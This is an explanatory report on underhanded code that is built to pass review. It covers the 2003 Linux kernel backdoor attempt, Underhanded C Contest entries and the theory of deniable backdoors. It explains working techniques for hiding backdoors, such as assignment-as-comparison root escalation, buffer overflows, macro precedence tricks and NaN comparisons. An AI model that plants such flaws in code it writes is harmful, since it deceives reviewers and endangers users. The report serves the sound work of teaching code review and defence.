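# Recognizing deliberately hidden malicious code: underhanded code contests, the xz Utils backdoor and AI code auditors

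## What counts as hidden malicious code, and what a reviewer can know

Hidden malicious code is code that someone deliberately plants in a program, written or placed so that people who inspect the program will miss it. It is usually a backdoor, which gives someone access or control that the software's users did not agree to. The main defence is code review, reading a proposed change or an existing program to judge whether it is correct and safe. AI models now do some of this reading. Known cases range from a one-character trick that an attacker tried on the Linux kernel in 2003 to the backdoor in xz Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems, which was discovered in March 2024. These cases were found in quite different ways, often through something other than skill at reading code.

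### A login program and how it reaches its users

Take a small program that checks passwords. Its author writes it as source code, which is text in a programming language, here C:

```c
int check_login(const char *user, const char *password)
{
    int ok = matches_stored_password(user, password);
    return ok;
}
```

Before a processor can run this text, a compiler must translate it into a compiled program, a file of machine instructions that people can barely read. Working out what such a file does without its source is called reverse engineering. Compiling is one step of the build, the automated sequence that turns source files into a program that runs. A build may also inspect the machine, generate more files and join separately compiled pieces.

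The function `matches_stored_password` is not in the file. It comes from a library, a collection of ready-made functions that many programs share. Any outside package a program needs is called a dependency, and dependencies can have their own dependencies. According to GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), 80% or more of the code in most applications comes from dependencies. The median JavaScript project named 10 dependencies directly, but among projects that recorded the full chain, the median was 683. Someone who reviews only the login program's own few lines therefore reads very little of the code that will run.

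The author keeps the source in a repository, which records every change along with who made it and when. Each recorded change is called a commit. When a version is ready, the project publishes a release tarball, an archive of source files for people to download and build. The tarball often isn't an exact copy of the repository. Many projects use GNU autoconf, a tool that works out how to build a program on a given machine, and *The xz attack shell script* (2024) notes that the scripts it generates usually go only into the tarball. Definitions differ on whether such an archive counts as source code. SLSA's *Terminology*, part of a framework for securing the path from programmer to user, reserves "source" for what people directly wrote or reviewed, and classifies a ZIP file of source code as a package, the output of a build. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, from a project that wants anyone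 to be able to recreate a program bit for bit, accepts a source archive as source code. The stricter definition is more useful to a reviewer, because quite possibly nobody has ever reviewed the extra files in the tarball.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) sorts the known attacks on open-source projects by the route attackers used to plant a secret way in. Attackers can push a malicious commit into the repository, as they did in 2021 with the programming language PHP. They can instead tamper with the release. In 2011, altered copies of vsFTPd, a file server, gave full control of the machine to anyone who entered ":)" as a username. Or they can go through a dependency, as the xz attacker did to reach OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to Linux servers remotely. All of these are supply-chain attacks in the usual sense, because they reach victims through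 software the victims already trust and install.

### Accident, obfuscation and disguise

Suppose an attacker adds two lines to the login program, just before it returns its answer:

```c
    if (strcmp(password, "let_me_in") == 0)
        ok = 1;
```

The function `strcmp` returns zero when two pieces of text match, so anyone who types `let_me_in` can log in as any user. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar addition to sudo, the Unix command for acting as another user, as its model of a backdoor. The secret password is the trigger, the input or condition that makes the hidden code misbehave. Without it, the program acts normally and passes its tests. The line that sets `ok` to 1 is the payload, the part that does the harm. This backdoor is poorly disguised, because any C programmer who reads the function will see it.

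The attacker could store the secret password as a list of numbers and reassemble it while the program runs. That would be obfuscated code, which is code that someone has made hard to read. Programmers compete to write it in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC). Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, set obfuscated code aside because a reviewer can see that a passage is hard to read without knowing what it does, and can then report it and refuse to trust it. This defence works only if someone looks at the code, and the xz attacker put a great deal of obfuscated code inside files that passed for test data.

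Underhanded code is source code that looks correct and readable but does something harmful, and can pass for an honest mistake if someone finds it. The Underhanded C Contest's *About* page asks for C that is "as readable, clear, innocent and straightforward as possible" and still carries out a hidden task. Its founders presented it as the "exact opposite" of the obfuscated contest, in the announcement that Shostack + Friends Blog's *2005 Underhanded C Contest* (2005) reproduced. An underhanded login program needs no secret password in its text. It might prepare the username and password for checking like this:

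```c
    char both[80];
    strcpy(both, user);
    strcat(both, password);
```

These lines put the two pieces of text side by side in a space of 80 bytes without checking that they fit. If they don't, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the excess carefully can take control of the program. This is a buffer overflow, one of the most familiar mistakes in C. The same code is an accidental vulnerability if its author forgot the check, and a backdoor if the author left it out in order to exploit the gap.

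### Deniability

A planted flaw is deniable if, once found, it can't be told from an accident. In *Backdoors* (2018), Thomas and Francillon tried to define precisely when a flaw is deniable. They model a program as a finite state machine, which is a set of states (waiting for a password, logged in, refused) with rules for moving between them. Every program has four versions of this machine: the one its developer had in mind, the one the program really implements, the one its user expects, and the one an analyst reconstructs by taking the program apart. They define a backdoor as an intentional construct that exists, at least in part, in the developer's version and the real one but not in the user's. It has an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state that the intruder reaches. In `let_me_in`, these are the password prompt, the comparison, the change to `ok` and the logged-in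 session.

Thomas and Francillon test for intent by checking whether the program itself contains the step from trigger to payload. With `let_me_in` it does, so they call it an intentional backdoor. With the overflow, the program contains no step from an overlong username to a hijacked session; the attacker's input creates it. They call such a flaw a deniable backdoor if there are non-technical grounds for suspecting intent, and an accidental vulnerability if there is no evidence of intent. They conclude that nobody can distinguish the two by technical means, because the difference lies in the developer's version of the machine, which an analyst can't access.

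The test is less exact than its formal definitions imply. A written-out path doesn't prove that whoever wrote it meant harm. Manufacturers often explain such paths as leftover debugging access, and sometimes that may be true. A typing slip can also produce a written-out path. In C, `=` sets a value while `==` compares two, so one missing character can turn a harmless check into a grant of privilege. The 2003 attacker relied on this, and Thomas and Francillon discuss that case alongside the bugs, although the privileged step was written out in the code.

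None of the eleven real backdoors they took apart, mostly from routers and cameras, was deniable. One D-Link router admitted any browser that identified itself with a string that, read backwards, contained "edit by 04882 joel backdoor". These cases don't show that real attackers ignore deniability, because all eleven had already been recognised as backdoors, and a successful deniable one would be listed as an ordinary bug.

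Evidence from outside the code can settle what the code cannot. Version history shows who added a line and when, and an analyst can ask whether the change had any legitimate purpose. GitHub, which uses the word "bugdoors" for backdoors disguised as bugs, treats a hijacked developer account as the most blatant sign. Its own numbers show why suspicion is not the normal response. In a random sample of 521 published security advisories, 17% concerned explicitly malicious behaviour, and such cases set off only 0.2% of the alerts that GitHub sent to developers. A reviewer who finds an overflow is therefore right, nearly always, to assume an accident, and that assumption is what protects the underhanded author. (Any bugdoor that nobody had recognised would, of course, be sitting among the other 83%.)

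### Reading against an author

Someone who plants a flaw considers how a reviewer will read the code, whereas a programmer who forgets a length check does not choose the spot for its obscurity. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* makes this point about cryptographic protocols. These protocols involve perhaps two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding errors in them years after publication. The paper describes a hostile opponent as, in effect, a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ* describes an earlier contest in which programs miscounted votes only on election day, so a test on any other day would not reveal the problem.

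An author can also tailor the flaw to a particular kind of reader. Wheeler describes a Python program that relies on `//`, which starts a comment in several other languages but means division in Python. It misleads only people who know another language, as most professionals do. Wheeler did not notice the trick even in an editor that colours comments differently from live code. Finding nothing wrong is weaker evidence against deliberately hidden flaws than against ordinary bugs, because the author was trying to make the code look clean.

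### Four steps and six kinds of knowledge

Detection involves noticing that something is wrong, locating the code responsible, explaining what it does, and judging whether it was deliberate. Different people can do these four jobs. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported slow logins, traced them to xz, and said he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. Florian Weimer was the first to isolate the injected code. A day later, Solar Designer (2024), in *Re*, a reply on the same mailing list, credited Gynvael Coldwind with probably the most elaborate analysis so far of the scripts that loaded it.

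A reviewer who knows that code is malicious may still not know where the flaw is. Even with the organisers' notes, Wheeler found it hard to locate the flaws in vote-counting programs from the 2004 contest. According to the notes, one program miscounted votes because it had a letter O in place of a zero. The program did contain that swap, but the miscount came from a misused remainder operator some lines further down.

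Experts can judge intent quickly when the malice is obvious. For *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), three experts checked 7,787 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, that earlier datasets had labelled malicious. Two tools located the sensitive operations, so the experts could judge intent there without reading whole packages. The work took about 287 expert-hours, or a little over two minutes per package, and all three experts agreed in 97.4% of cases. They judged 1,367 of the packages harmless. But they were looking for a recognizable malicious action, and the overflow in the login program contains none, so their agreement doesn't show how well experts would judge deniable code.

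A finder needs to know different things depending on the job and the disguise. The list below is this report's own, not taken from any of these works. It is meant for comparing cases and uses the login program as the example.

- The programming language: `strcpy` goes on copying until the text ends, however small the space it is copying into.
- Baseline knowledge, meaning how the system normally behaves: a wrong password should produce an error message, and this one started a new process.
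- Known disguises: a reader who has met `=` in place of `==` checks every condition for it.
- The subject matter: a cryptographer can see that the method for scrambling stored passwords is weak, although every line does what it appears to do.
- The origin of the files: the release tarball contains a line that is not in the repository.
- Exploit knowledge, meaning how to turn a flaw into working control: someone who has done it can tell whether an overlong username merely crashes the program or hands over the machine.

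Some of these don't require reading the source. The ROSA tool automates a form of baseline knowledge by trying many inputs and comparing the requests that the program makes to the operating system. Wrong passwords should all lead to similar requests, but `let_me_in` leads to different ones.

Reading source code cannot reveal a backdoor that exists only in the compiled program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such a backdoor in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He described a C compiler altered to recognise the Unix login program and compile it so that it also accepted a password of his choosing. A second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations when compiling it. Thompson could then delete them from the source. Every later compiler built with the altered one would still contain them, and every login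 program those compilers built would accept his password, with "no trace in source anywhere".

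## 2003 to 2009: a planted kernel change and the first contests

In November 2003 someone broke into a server that distributed the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and added two lines to one file. In this extract the last line was there already:

```c
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
retval = -ECHILD;
```

The lines belong to `wait4`, a kernel function that pauses a program until another program it started has finished. `options` holds the settings the calling program passed in, and `current->uid` is the number of the user running that program. User number 0 is root, the administrator, who can do anything on the machine. Felten thought an expert reading the addition casually would take it for harmless error checking that rejects a forbidden combination of settings (*The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, CITP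 Blog, 2013).

C evaluates a condition joined by `&&` from left to right and stops at the first part that is false. In an ordinary call the settings don't match, so C never reaches the second part, `current->uid = 0`. It reaches that part only if a caller passes exactly `__WCLONE` and `__WALL` together. Two equals signs would check whether the user is root, but the single one makes the user root. An assignment in C also has a value, which is whatever it stored, and C treats 0 as false. The whole condition is therefore false, so the program skips the error line and the call continues normally, but the caller now has full control of the machine.

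The trigger was well chosen, since no normal program has a reason to combine those two settings. Contrary to some reports at the time, only an attacker who could already run a program on the target machine could use it, as Corbet (2003) pointed out in *An attempt to backdoor the kernel*.

### How the change came to light

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and the other leading developers kept the master copy of the kernel in a system called BitKeeper. Some programmers couldn't or wouldn't use it, so BitMover, the company that made it, also published the code through an older system, CVS. Nobody was supposed to change the CVS copy directly. McVoy explained in *BK2CVS problem* (2003) that BitMover produced the CVS files on its own machines, copied them to a public server, and compared checksums of the two sets every night. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, and it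 almost always changes if the contents do. On 5 November the checksums for `kernel/exit.c` did not match.

McVoy then looked at the file's history and found three extra entries under the login name of David Miller, a well-known kernel developer. One added two lines without explanation. Another removed 58 lines, and two minutes later the last put 58 lines back, with a remark that its author had worked on the wrong file. Genuine entries ended with a pointer to the matching change in BitKeeper, but these had none. Corbet and Felten both say the missing pointer stood out. McVoy says the nightly comparison came first, and that he used the missing pointer to work out that someone had changed the public server directly. Either way, the discovery required knowing where the file should have come from but no knowledge of C.

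McVoy reported the intrusion without understanding the code. In his first message, he called it "not a big deal" and did not include the lines. Another developer asked to see them out of curiosity, and McVoy posted them about an hour and a half later. Within 25 minutes, Chad Kitching wrote that they looked like an attempt to backdoor the kernel. McVoy replied, "Good eyes, I missed that."

Jones (2003), in *How a backdoor in the Linux kernel was thwarted, from RISKS*, concluded from the exchange that at least two very experienced programmers had looked at the lines and seen only slightly odd code. That count is probably one too high, because Zwane Mwaikambo, who had answered "That looks odd", later wrote that he had meant something closer to "that looks like fun". Kitching diagnosed the code quickly, but he had just two lines to examine and knew that an intruder might have put them there.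 In an email reproduced in Miller and Barr's *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt*, Torvalds described the task without that help as finding two lines, made to look innocuous, among five million. Miller and Barr nevertheless presented the episode as a vindication of the open-source maxim that many eyes make all bugs shallow, although a scheduled script found the code and the developers then explained it.

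Torvalds said the planted code could not have reached a release, because changes got into the kernel either through BitKeeper or as emailed patches, and somebody read the patches to core files. Theodore Ts'o, another senior developer, said a distributor who built from the CVS copy might have shipped it. McVoy worried that a programmer working from that copy could have sent in a patch that included the two lines. He estimated that the change lasted less than a day, so none of these possibilities was tested. Ts'o thought a forged email to Torvalds, with the malicious line hidden among plausible ones, might have had a better chance of succeeding.

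### Could it have passed for a typing mistake?

Typing `=` for `==` is one of the most common slips in C, so the change could have passed for an accident. A programmer who knew the kernel could still have found reasons to doubt that. Kitching noticed that the error line would have been useless even if the condition had worked, because the next line overwrites `retval`. A reader commenting on Felten's post asked what the check would be for if the second equals sign were put back. It would forbid a harmless combination of settings, only for root and only when the caller used no other setting with them, which has no obvious purpose.

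The extra parentheses around `current->uid = 0` helped the disguise but don't prove intent, so a popular argument based on them is weaker. Tomas Szepe noted on the mailing list that they prevent a warning from gcc, the usual C compiler, and Markham (2003), in *Comments on "An attempt to backdoor the kernel"*, concluded that the attacker must have known this. But `&&` binds more tightly than `=`, so the compiler would have rejected the line without them, as another of Felten's readers pointed out. Many programmers also put parentheses around an ordinary `==` comparison in the same position.

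The break-in and the borrowed login name show that the change was deliberate. One of Corbet's readers said the intruder had picked a bad name to borrow, since nobody who knew Miller's work would suspect him. A newcomer who had just received permission to make changes might have found it much harder to convince people of their innocence.

Private examiners were then checking the source code of American voting machines, and Jones, a computer scientist, thought they should expect tricks of this kind. The coding rules for voting systems already banned assignments inside conditions, and automated checks were good at finding them. Jones expected a capable attacker to obey the rules and hide the flaw some other way.

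### Votes that count correctly until election day

A year later, programmers were competing to write similarly deceptive code. Horn (2004), in *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, announced a competition for C code that appears to count votes correctly but doesn't, and credited the idea to the obfuscated C contest and the electronic-voting scandals of the day. Wheeler later looked for earlier underhanded code contests and found none.

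Entrants in Horn's Obfuscated V Contest had to write a tiny vote-counting program that favoured a candidate. The program was supposed to read a string of letters, count K as a vote for Kerry, B for Bush and N for Nader, put any other character under "Other", ignore blanks, and print four totals. Entrants could start from a correct program that Horn supplied, and they earned a bonus if the total number of votes still came out right.

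They could enter in one of two categories, with a program that cheated all the time or one that counted honestly until 2 November 2004, the day of the presidential election. Under Horn's rules, the organisers would run every program in the second category on 1 November and expect a correct tally. On 2 November the judges would read the code, pick the program that looked most correct, and run it. If it miscounted, it won. Otherwise, they moved on to the next.

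Paul Parkanzky won the election-day category with a program that relies on the spelling of dates. The word "second" is one letter longer than "first" or "third", and the extra letter overruns the space set aside for it and shifts votes to Bush. Such a program doesn't have to compare today's date with election day, which is the check a suspicious reader would look for. Scott Craver, also in that category, used a variable named `l`, the lower-case letter L, which took the value 104 on election day. A later line multiplied Bush's count by `l`, which a reader would mistake for the number 1. Michal Zalewski won the other category by declaring a second variable named `t`. In C the inner declaration hides the outer one, so a line that seemed to use the first `t` used the second.

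The Obfuscated V Contest results list 41 programs, each with a single mark out of ten for creativity, believability and accuracy of the count. One entrant used the kernel attacker's trick, `=` for `==`, and got 3.3. Five programs that did little more than put the letter `l` where the digit 1 belonged got between 3.7 and 4.0, while Parkanzky and Zalewski got 7.0 and 7.3. These marks can't establish that the familiar disguises were easy to see, because a trick that several people submit loses points for creativity however well it works on a reader. The collection may also understate what the entrants could do. Wheeler sent in several programs, and the judges kept only his first and easiest in each category.

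### Craver's rules

Craver, a professor at Binghamton University who worked on deception in information security, launched the Underhanded C Contest in 2005 and acknowledged Horn's contest as the inspiration. It ran every year until 2009 and returned from 2013 to 2015. In each contest, entrants had to write a program that did a small data-processing job while secretly performing another task. In 2005, the program had to process images and secretly mark each one with a fingerprint. According to the contest, the judges couldn't choose between a huge, sophisticated program and a simple one that was closer to what they had asked for, so they named two winners.

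Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009) gave more points to short, readable code because a few clear lines leave fewer places to hide malicious behaviour. The defence described earlier, rejecting code that is hard to follow, also doesn't work against such programs.

Entries also earned points for deniability, which meant that the flaw, once found, had to look like a beginner's mistake. In 2009 the judges also considered whether the person who triggered the flaw could deny intent. Mason Malone's entry had a powerful hole that let an attacker inject commands into a database, and the programmer could plausibly have left it by accident. But the judges marked it down because the attacker's input looked conspicuously like an attack and went into a file that somebody might audit later.

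The third rule concerned syntax colouring. Most programmers read code in an editor that shows comments, numbers, names and quoted text in different colours. Live code made to look like a comment therefore appears in the wrong colour, as does a letter `l` made to look like a number. Several of the tricks from 2004 would have done worse under this rule, which pushed entrants towards flaws in ordinary code that colouring would not reveal.

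### A missing comma

Entrants in the 2009 contest had to write a program that sorts airline luggage. Check-in clerks add records to a file, each with a time, a luggage number, a flight, two airport codes and a free-text comment. If a passenger changes flights, the clerk adds a new record that replaces the old one. The program must print the current records that match a request. The hidden task was to make the program misroute a bag whenever a clerk typed the right sort of comment. The clerk could not alter any other field. The results did not appear until April 2013, and Craver apologised for the delay in *The 6th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (2013).

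Sam Blackburn won with a 99-line program that, like several others, cleaned up bad language in the comments. It has a list of words, each followed by its replacement, and the list ends like this:

```c
    "damn", "d*mn"
    "bitch", "b*tch"
```

A comma is missing after `"d*mn"`. C reports no error because it joins adjacent pieces of quoted text, which lets programmers split a long message over several lines. The list therefore pairs "damn" with the replacement "d*mnbitch", and the comment grows by five characters each time the program censors that word.

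What happens next depends on how the program lays out a record in memory. Here are the fields in order, with the position of each one's first byte:

```c
long long int timestamp;  /* byte 0  */
char caseid[9];           /* byte 8  */
char flight[7];           /* byte 17 */
char depart[4];           /* byte 24 */
char arrive[4];           /* byte 28 */
char comment[64];         /* byte 32 */
int  delete;              /* byte 96 */
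```

The five text fields take up 9 + 7 + 4 + 4 + 64 = 88 bytes. Compilers start a whole number such as `delete` at a multiple of four bytes and leave a gap if the previous field ends elsewhere. If the text took up 87 bytes, an unused byte after the comment would absorb the first character of an overrun. Because 88 is a multiple of four, there is no gap, and the first character past the end of the comment is written into `delete`. Any nonzero value there marks the record as deleted.

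Suppose the comment is 63 characters long, the most that fits with the zero byte C adds to the end of every text. If the filter moves the rest of the comment along to make room, the text grows to 68 characters, the last four overwrite all of `delete`, and the luggage record disappears. By this arithmetic, a clerk's comment would need at least 60 characters for the trick to work, so a tester who typed only the one word might see nothing go wrong.

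The missing comma also has a smaller effect, unrelated to luggage. The program no longer searches for the last word on the list, so it doesn't censor that word. Someone who tested the filter one word at a time would notice this, and would probably put the comma back without ever discovering the hidden behavior.

### A zero in the wrong place

One of the runners-up, by an entrant called RHays, is 71 lines long. It compares pieces of text with a function named `safe_strcmp`, which returns zero for a match, as the standard `strcmp` does. The "safe" version also copes with a missing text, which it is meant to treat as an empty one. This line handles the case where `x` or `y` is missing:

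```c
return (y != 0 && x == 0 && *y != '\0')
    || (x != 0 && *x == '0' && x != '\0');
```

In C, `'\0'` is the zero byte that marks the end of a text, whereas `'0'` is the printable digit. The first row correctly treats `x` and `y` as different if `x` is missing and `y` contains something. The second row should do the same with `x` and `y` swapped, using `*x != '\0'` to check that `x` contains something. Instead it has `*x == '0'`, which is true only if `x` begins with the digit zero. The last comparison, `x != '\0'`, lacks its asterisk, so it only checks again that `x` exists. It does include the `'\0'` that a reader expects to see, and the organisers thought that this clumsy, redundant check made the line look like amateur work.

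The mistake would be harmless if the program never compared a real text with a missing one. A second mistake makes sure that it does. A user supplies four search patterns, for luggage number, flight, departure and arrival, but the loop that checks them runs five times:

```c
for ( i = 0; i < 5; ++i )        /* should stop at 4 */
    if ( safe_strcmp( argv[i+1], "-" )   /* not a wildcard */
         && safe_strcmp( t->fields[i+1], argv[i+1] ) )
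        return;                  /* no match: don't print */
```

On the fifth round the program compares the clerk's comment with a fifth pattern that does not exist. For nearly every comment, the faulty line reports no difference and the record prints normally. But if the comment begins with a zero, the line reports a difference and the program drops the record. The organisers give the example "0ffered passenger compensation", where an auditor would easily mistake the zero for a capital O. The programmer used the same visual trick to hide the fault from the code's reviewer.

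The two mistakes also hide each other. If RHays had written the second row correctly and left the loop alone, every record with a comment would have vanished, and the first test would have exposed the program. RHays included three automatic checks of `safe_strcmp`, which compare a missing text with an empty one, an empty one with a missing one, and two missing ones. All three pass, which could falsely reassure a reviewer, but none compares a missing text with a non-empty one, the only case that matters here.

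### A macro without its parentheses

Entrants in the 2008 contest had to write a program that censors an image by blacking out rectangles but leaves the hidden parts recoverable. According to the Underhanded C Contest (2008), there were more than 100 entries, and many used one of a few standard approaches. A common one was to append the original picture to the end of the censored file, where image viewers ignore it. Linus Åkesson took third place with a particularly neat version of this.

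Images in the PPM format store a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. If the largest permitted value, `max`, is below 256, each takes one byte and a pixel takes three. Otherwise a pixel takes six. Åkesson's program works out the number with a macro, a shorthand that C replaces with its full text before compiling:

```c
#define BYTESPERPIXEL(fits8bits) (3 << (!fits8bits))
```

The sign `!` turns true into 0 and false into 1, and `3 << 1` doubles the 3. So if the values fit in one byte the answer should be 3, and if they don't it should be 6. But a macro pastes in text, and does not work out its value first. The author left out the parentheses that would have kept the pasted text together, and `!` binds more tightly than `<` or `>`, so it applies only to whatever stands directly after it. For an ordinary image, with `max` equal to 255, this is the result:

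| The program has | C reads the part after `3 <<` as | Value of that part | Bytes per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| `BYTESPERPIXEL(256 > max)` | `(!256) > 255`, or 0 > 255 | 0 | 3 |
| `BYTESPERPIXEL(max < 256)` | `(!255) < 256`, or 0 < 256 | 1 | 6 |

"256 is greater than max" and "max is less than 256" mean the same thing to a reader. Åkesson used the first form to reserve memory, read the image and censor it, and the second only once, to write the result. For a picture of a million pixels, the program handles three million bytes and then writes six million. It reserves memory for the censored copy and the original in two successive requests, ordered so that the original normally sits directly after the censored copy, and the extra three million bytes are therefore the uncensored picture.

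The macro also makes the program look thorough by appearing to handle the rarer images with six bytes per pixel, though it fails completely on them. The organisers drew a general principle from this: "make the common case evil, and the uncommon case wrong." A tester who tried a rare image would see that the program plainly doesn't work, and would have good reason to think the author careless.

Akesson (2009) wrote in *Leaky redaction* that the aim was to write a program that would pass a code review and whose hidden behaviour the author could explain away as a bug. But the censored file was twice the expected size, so someone could catch this program without reading the source.

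John Meacham's winning program, 55 lines long, had no such weakness. It used a variant of the format that stores pixel values as written-out numbers, and replaced every digit inside the rectangle with a 0, which left the file the same size. A value of 7 became 0, and 255 became 000. Both mean zero, so the rectangle looks solid black, but each value keeps its original number of digits. In a scan of black text on white paper, black is close to 0 and white close to 255, so anyone who opens the file as text can tell ink from paper and read the censored words.

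### Misread characters and misread rules

Blackburn's comma, RHays's zero and the letter `l` in Craver's vote counter are visual tricks, in which the reader supplies a missing character or mistakes one character for another. Åkesson's macro exploits the rules of C, so a reader can see every character correctly and still be wrong about what the code does. Emmanuel Colbus's luggage program from 2009 also relies on those rules. Its pattern for reading input contains `\n`, the sign for a new line, which in that position matches any amount of blank space, including none. A clerk could therefore type a complete false record inside a comment, and the program would treat it as a separate record.

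The division isn't clean, because some visual tricks also depend on the rules of the language. The organisers called Blackburn's entry visual deception, but the missing comma would have stopped the program from compiling if C did not join adjacent strings. The slip in the 2003 kernel lines is also visual, but it does damage only because C accepts an assignment as a condition.

The distinction is still useful to a reviewer because the remedies differ. Clearer fonts and slower reading help against a misread character, but they don't help someone who doesn't know how `!` binds, who needs to learn the rule or use a tool that applies it. Wheeler later judged that a small set of simple tools and habits could greatly reduce the risk from both. Meacham's program fits neither category, because it contains no misleading character and relies on no obscure rule of C. To object to it, a reviewer has to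 know enough about the subject matter to consider what the digits in an image file reveal.

### What the judges did not measure

The contests show that such programs can be written, and the published explanations are good teaching material. But the contests are much weaker evidence of how often a reviewer would miss the flaw. The judges knew that every entry was malicious and what it was supposed to do, and they awarded marks for wit and even for spite. They called programs "plausibly deniable" in their own opinion, without testing the programs on anyone who had to decide whether the author was guilty. Horn published every entry he judged, but the Underhanded C Contest's website presents mainly winners and runners-up, so the public sees only a selection. Wheeler had asked for the full set but had not received it when his study appeared.

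Judges occasionally reported being fooled. In *2014 Winners* (2015), Craver admitted that he had stared at one very short, readable program for some time without finding the bug, which was in a function that the entrant had described but left out. The organisers of the 2008 contest said it had not been easy to work out what more than 100 programs secretly did. These judges knew there was something to find, and nobody recorded how many programs fooled them or for how long.

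Schneier on Security's *Underhanded C Contest* (2005), a short notice of the first contest, drew a comment about a case closer to ordinary working conditions. Clive Robinson described having once hidden an encryption key leak in an employer's product to prove that the company's checks were inadequate. In this single, self-reported case, the code passed the company's whole review process, and Robinson owned up when the product was already in beta testing.

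Another commenter on the same page, JohnJ, proposed an experiment that the contests lacked. Students would receive the source code of five programs, be told that at least one was malicious, and try to find the bad code. Because some of the programs could be harmless, the experiment would also show how often readers mistake a harmless program for a malicious one.

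## 2013 to 2021: later contests and invisible characters

When the Underhanded C Contest returned in 2013, its rules still treated a misread letter as equal to a memory error. Craver (2014), in *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open*, asked only for a clever flaw that passes visual inspection. But the winners of these years had mostly moved away from visual tricks. A reader could see every character of their programs correctly, and often each file made sense by itself.

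The 2013 contest asked for a program that measures how closely two members of a social network are connected, but secretly lets an attacker appear close to strangers and so gain access to their accounts. *2013 Winners* (Craver, 2014) gave first place to a 54-line program by Alex Olson, split over two files. The program first checks whether a moderator has banned either user. One file declares that this check stores its answer in an `int`, a whole number that usually takes four bytes. The other file stores a `long`, which on many systems takes eight. The answer therefore also fills the next four bytes, where the program keeps the distance between the two users. For an account called "!!!", the check writes −1 in both places, and the program treats −1 as the shortest possible distance.

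Linus Åkesson, whose image-censoring program took third place in 2008, also placed a flaw between two files that year. He pointed out in *Obsessbook* that an author who submitted the two files for review separately would run very little risk of discovery.

Gaëtan Leurent's entry went further, because part of what a reviewer reads is missing from the compiled program. It turns a username into a number `h` and uses that number to pick one of 151 places in a table:

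```c
h = abs(h) % HASHSIZE;      /* HASHSIZE is 151 */
// Extra sanity check
if (h < 0 || h >= HASHSIZE)
  h = 0;
```

An `int` normally runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart. On most machines, taking its absolute value gives the same negative number, and the remainder after division by 151 is −2. The C standard does not define the absolute value of that number, so a compiler may assume that the case never arises. An optimising compiler therefore treats `h` as never negative and deletes the sanity check that should catch the error. An attacker with the right username can then make the program write two places before the start of the table, where the program stores the distance it is about to report.

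Karen Pease won the 2014 Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants had to scan messages under a secret government surveillance order and covertly alert the watched user. According to the contest's *Review of the 2014 Challenge*, Pease's program logs each match in a 16-byte space meant for four records of four bytes: year, request number, position and day. It logs the year inside a leap-year test. The test is a macro that repeats its argument, so the program can log the year up to three times, but it reaches three only if the year is a multiple of 100. A needless check of the system clock ensures this by overwriting the current date and leaving the year at 0. The three years and the request number fill the space. The fifth record spills into the variable that holds the address for the next write and redirects that write to the user's account. The last record then sets the account's creation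 date to zero, and anyone who knows the secret can look up that date.

### A fake warhead

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction, sponsored the 2015 contest. In the contest's scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each one contains real fissile material. A gamma-ray scan would show this, but it would also reveal how the weapon is built. The countries therefore agree on a program that analyzes the scan and outputs only yes or no.

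Entrants wrote the function that decided whether an object under test matched a genuine warhead. It received two lists of gamma-ray counts, one from the object and one from the warhead, with each count covering a narrow band of energy. It also received a threshold for how similar the lists had to be. The function had to work properly in general but accept a fake under conditions that the host country could arrange.

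About a third of the more than 40 entries used the same trick, according to Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*. Computers store the result of an undefined calculation, such as 0 divided by 0, as a special value called NaN, for "not a number". Asking whether NaN is less than something gives the answer false. So does asking whether it is greater. Peter Eastman's entry ended with this line:

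```c
return (correlation < threshold ? 0 : 1);
```

The code returns 0 if the correlation is below the threshold and 1 otherwise, so it accepts the warhead when the correlation is NaN. Returning 1 only if the correlation is at least the threshold would give the same result for every real number but would reject the warhead for NaN. To produce the NaN, Eastman subtracted the known background radiation from each count and replaced negative results with zero. If no count in the test exceeds the background, every entry becomes zero and the correlation is 0 divided by 0.

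The judges mostly passed over these programs. Some entrants assumed that the host country could put a NaN in the input. Other programs worked only under contrived conditions, and Eastman's conditions may be hard to meet in practice, since real measurements contain noise and some counts would probably exceed the background. Many programs divided without first checking for zero, which an experienced C programmer notices at once. Michael Dunphy's included a check, but a missing `&` in a declaration kept its warning from reaching the function that needed it.

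Philipp Klenze's NaN entry was a runner-up because a host country could trigger its flaw by physical means. The entry compares the two scans using a standard formula for the probability of each count, which fails when a count is too large. Klenze put the limit at 1,686 and suggested packing the fake with a short-lived radioactive substance that has one strong peak, at about 1,860.

Other entries hid flaws that depended on the computer instead of the warhead. Stephen Oman's program divides each count by the length of the scan. If the host sets the clock back during the measurement, every count becomes negative and the later comparisons pass. Inspection experts told the organisers that they could not rule out such tampering, since the host might have physical custody of the machine. The judges still preferred flaws triggered by the test object, because these required no extra assumptions.

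### One type name, two sizes

Åkesson won with 66 lines of code in three files. The program checks that the test object emits enough total radiation, smooths both scans to bring out their peaks, and compares the shapes with a standard measure from mass spectrometry. The measure is 1 for identical shapes and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In the accompanying documentation, Åkesson recommended a threshold of 0.6.

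The header file `match.h`, which holds declarations for other files to share, contains this line:

```c
typedef double float_t; /* Desired precision for floating-point vectors */
```

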